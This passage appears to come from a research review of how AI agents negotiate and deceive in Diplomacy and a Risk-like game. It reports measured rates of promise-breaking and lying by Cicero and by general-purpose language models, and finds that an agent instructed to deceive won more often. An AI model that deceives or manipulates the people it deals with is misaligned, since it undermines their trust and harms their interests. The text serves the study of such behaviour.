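Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. They found them in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the cases their program flagged were actually broken commitments.

People nonetheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. They admitted lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. The players knew that an AI was taking part and usually worked out which players it controlled, so Cicero's relative reliability did little to make them trust it.

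### Did the words win the games?

Cicero won 20 of Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games. It occupied 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It also averaged more supply centres than human players did with each of the seven powers.

However, Cicero was less persuasive than people. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talking began and counted a suggestion as successful if the receiver's final orders included it and the original plan did not. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Some players might have changed their plans without any message, which could inflate both figures.

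The researchers then had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. The messages were ordinary English, statements about game actions only, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres on average. The best kind of message added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

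This is good evidence that Cicero's tactics mattered far more than its messages when it played itself. It is weaker evidence about games between people, because copies of Cicero followed only 7% of each other's suggestions, and a message can't help much if the receiver seldom acts on it.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages reveal what people will do next. Models predicted the whole next board from the current board and one player's orders. The table shows how often their predictions were exactly right.

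| Model | No messages | That player's messages | Messages with the text blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Diplomacy games | 18.3% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 8.9% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.8% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

Only GPT-6-Sol improved noticeably, and more than half of its gain remained when the text was removed. Information about the other players' plans could have helped the models a lot. In games without negotiation, a larger trained model predicted 20.8% of boards correctly when it saw only one player's orders and 65.1% when it saw everyone's.

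The test makes it hard for messages to improve the score, though. A single misplaced unit makes the whole predicted board count as wrong, one player sees only a fraction of the conversations, and 44% of the samples contained no messages. When Ni and colleagues scored predictions of other players' individual orders, messages still added only about one point for two of the models and nothing for GPT-6-Luna. These models therefore learned little from the messages, but a person who knew the other players might have learned more.

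### Language models with no Diplomacy training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) let general-purpose models play the full game by describing the board in text. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. For four of the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to find each promise in eight games per model and check it against the orders that followed.

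The average promise-breaking rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The models broke 10–30% of promises to stay neutral and 19–49% of promises not to attack, but 60–78% of promises to join an attack and 66–76% of promises to support another unit.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires a correctly written order. Across the tested models, the game rejected 6–14% of orders. Support orders were frequently invalid, so some broken promises may have been mistakes.

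Talking did not always help the stronger player. When Duffy and colleagues switched messages off, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combined survival, supply centres and early victory. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their land. They did not test whether the two leads differed significantly, so the result is only weak evidence that messages hurt o3. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gives some support. It found that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, also ended with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, but that DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline.

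Duffy and colleagues also replayed one moment in a game where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each. Lies worked 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies did markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But Mistral-Small played all the listeners. The researchers also counted any improvement in its stated attitude as a success, so the result doesn't show that Turkey's enemies stopped attacking.

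### Four players with secret goals

Diplomacy is so complex that it is hard to separate skill at negotiating from skill at planning. *Cooperate to Compete* therefore introduces a simpler game, based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints between regions. Each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they own or border.

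There are only two diagonal pairs, so at least two of the four players must want the same regions. Players with different pairs can help each other for most of the game, but each must eventually stop the other from finishing first. They therefore have the same reason as Red and Blue to ally early and break the alliance later.

On its turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also attack neighbours or place up to two troops on another player's territory. Promising troops is cheap talk, but placing them is not, because the receiver gets them immediately and the giver can't take them back.

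The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. The researchers saved every conversation, and each agent wrote private reasons for its messages and actions. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from the transcripts, and a program checked whether the players carried them out. GPT-5.2 also used the private reasons to judge whether an agent was deceptive, which could not be done for human players.

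Forty people played 82 games in total, with one person against three AI agents in each game. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions, replacing the human first with a random mixture of the six models and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
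| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People won about as often as the best model but made very different deals. They more often ended negotiations without a deal, and they received nearly six promises of troops for every one they gave. One passage in the paper puts their deal rate at 83.5%, still below the models' rate. The models may have agreed so readily partly because their prompt labeled conversation the "collude" tool and included instructions to use it to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals.

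The paper calls people significantly less reliable than the models, but its tests support this only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mixed models could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements, although it was deceptive in nearly a third of its negotiations. An agent can keep every term of a deal while hiding why it wants the deal, so a low promise-breaking rate doesn't show that its messages are honest.

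### Silencing or coaching one player

To find out what helps an agent win, the researchers changed how one agent negotiated in 162 starting positions and compared its results with those of an unmodified agent.

| Change to one agent | Games won | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to demand better terms | 30.9% | 0.024 |
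| Told to seek troops from others | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

These differences are large enough to matter, but each is based on a small number of wins. For example, the silent agent won 20 games instead of 36. None of the five comparisons would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations that involved deception from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%. The agent seems to have gained mainly by misleading others about the purpose of deals rather than by breaking them. Its extra wins came at other players' expense, but we can't tell whether the players it deceived lost more than those outside the conversation.

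The silent agent's losses also have several possible causes. It could neither propose alliances nor receive offers, while the other three could still talk and agree to attack it. Switching off the channel for everyone would have left the average win rate at 25%, because each game has one winner among four players. Comparing win rates with and without the channel could therefore show which players gain from talk, but not whether players gain on average.

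Players can communicate even in a game without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that in Diplomacy without negotiation, players make some moves to show their intentions. Switching messages off therefore measures what words add to these signals, though players may signal differently when they can't talk.

Replaying a single turn, as Duffy and colleagues did with Turkey, would test a message's effect more cleanly. An experimenter could fix the position and vary the message as Lorè and colleagues did in their replays, with irrelevant text and silence as controls. Playing each version to the end many times would show how much the message helped or hurt the sender, the receiver and the players who never saw it.
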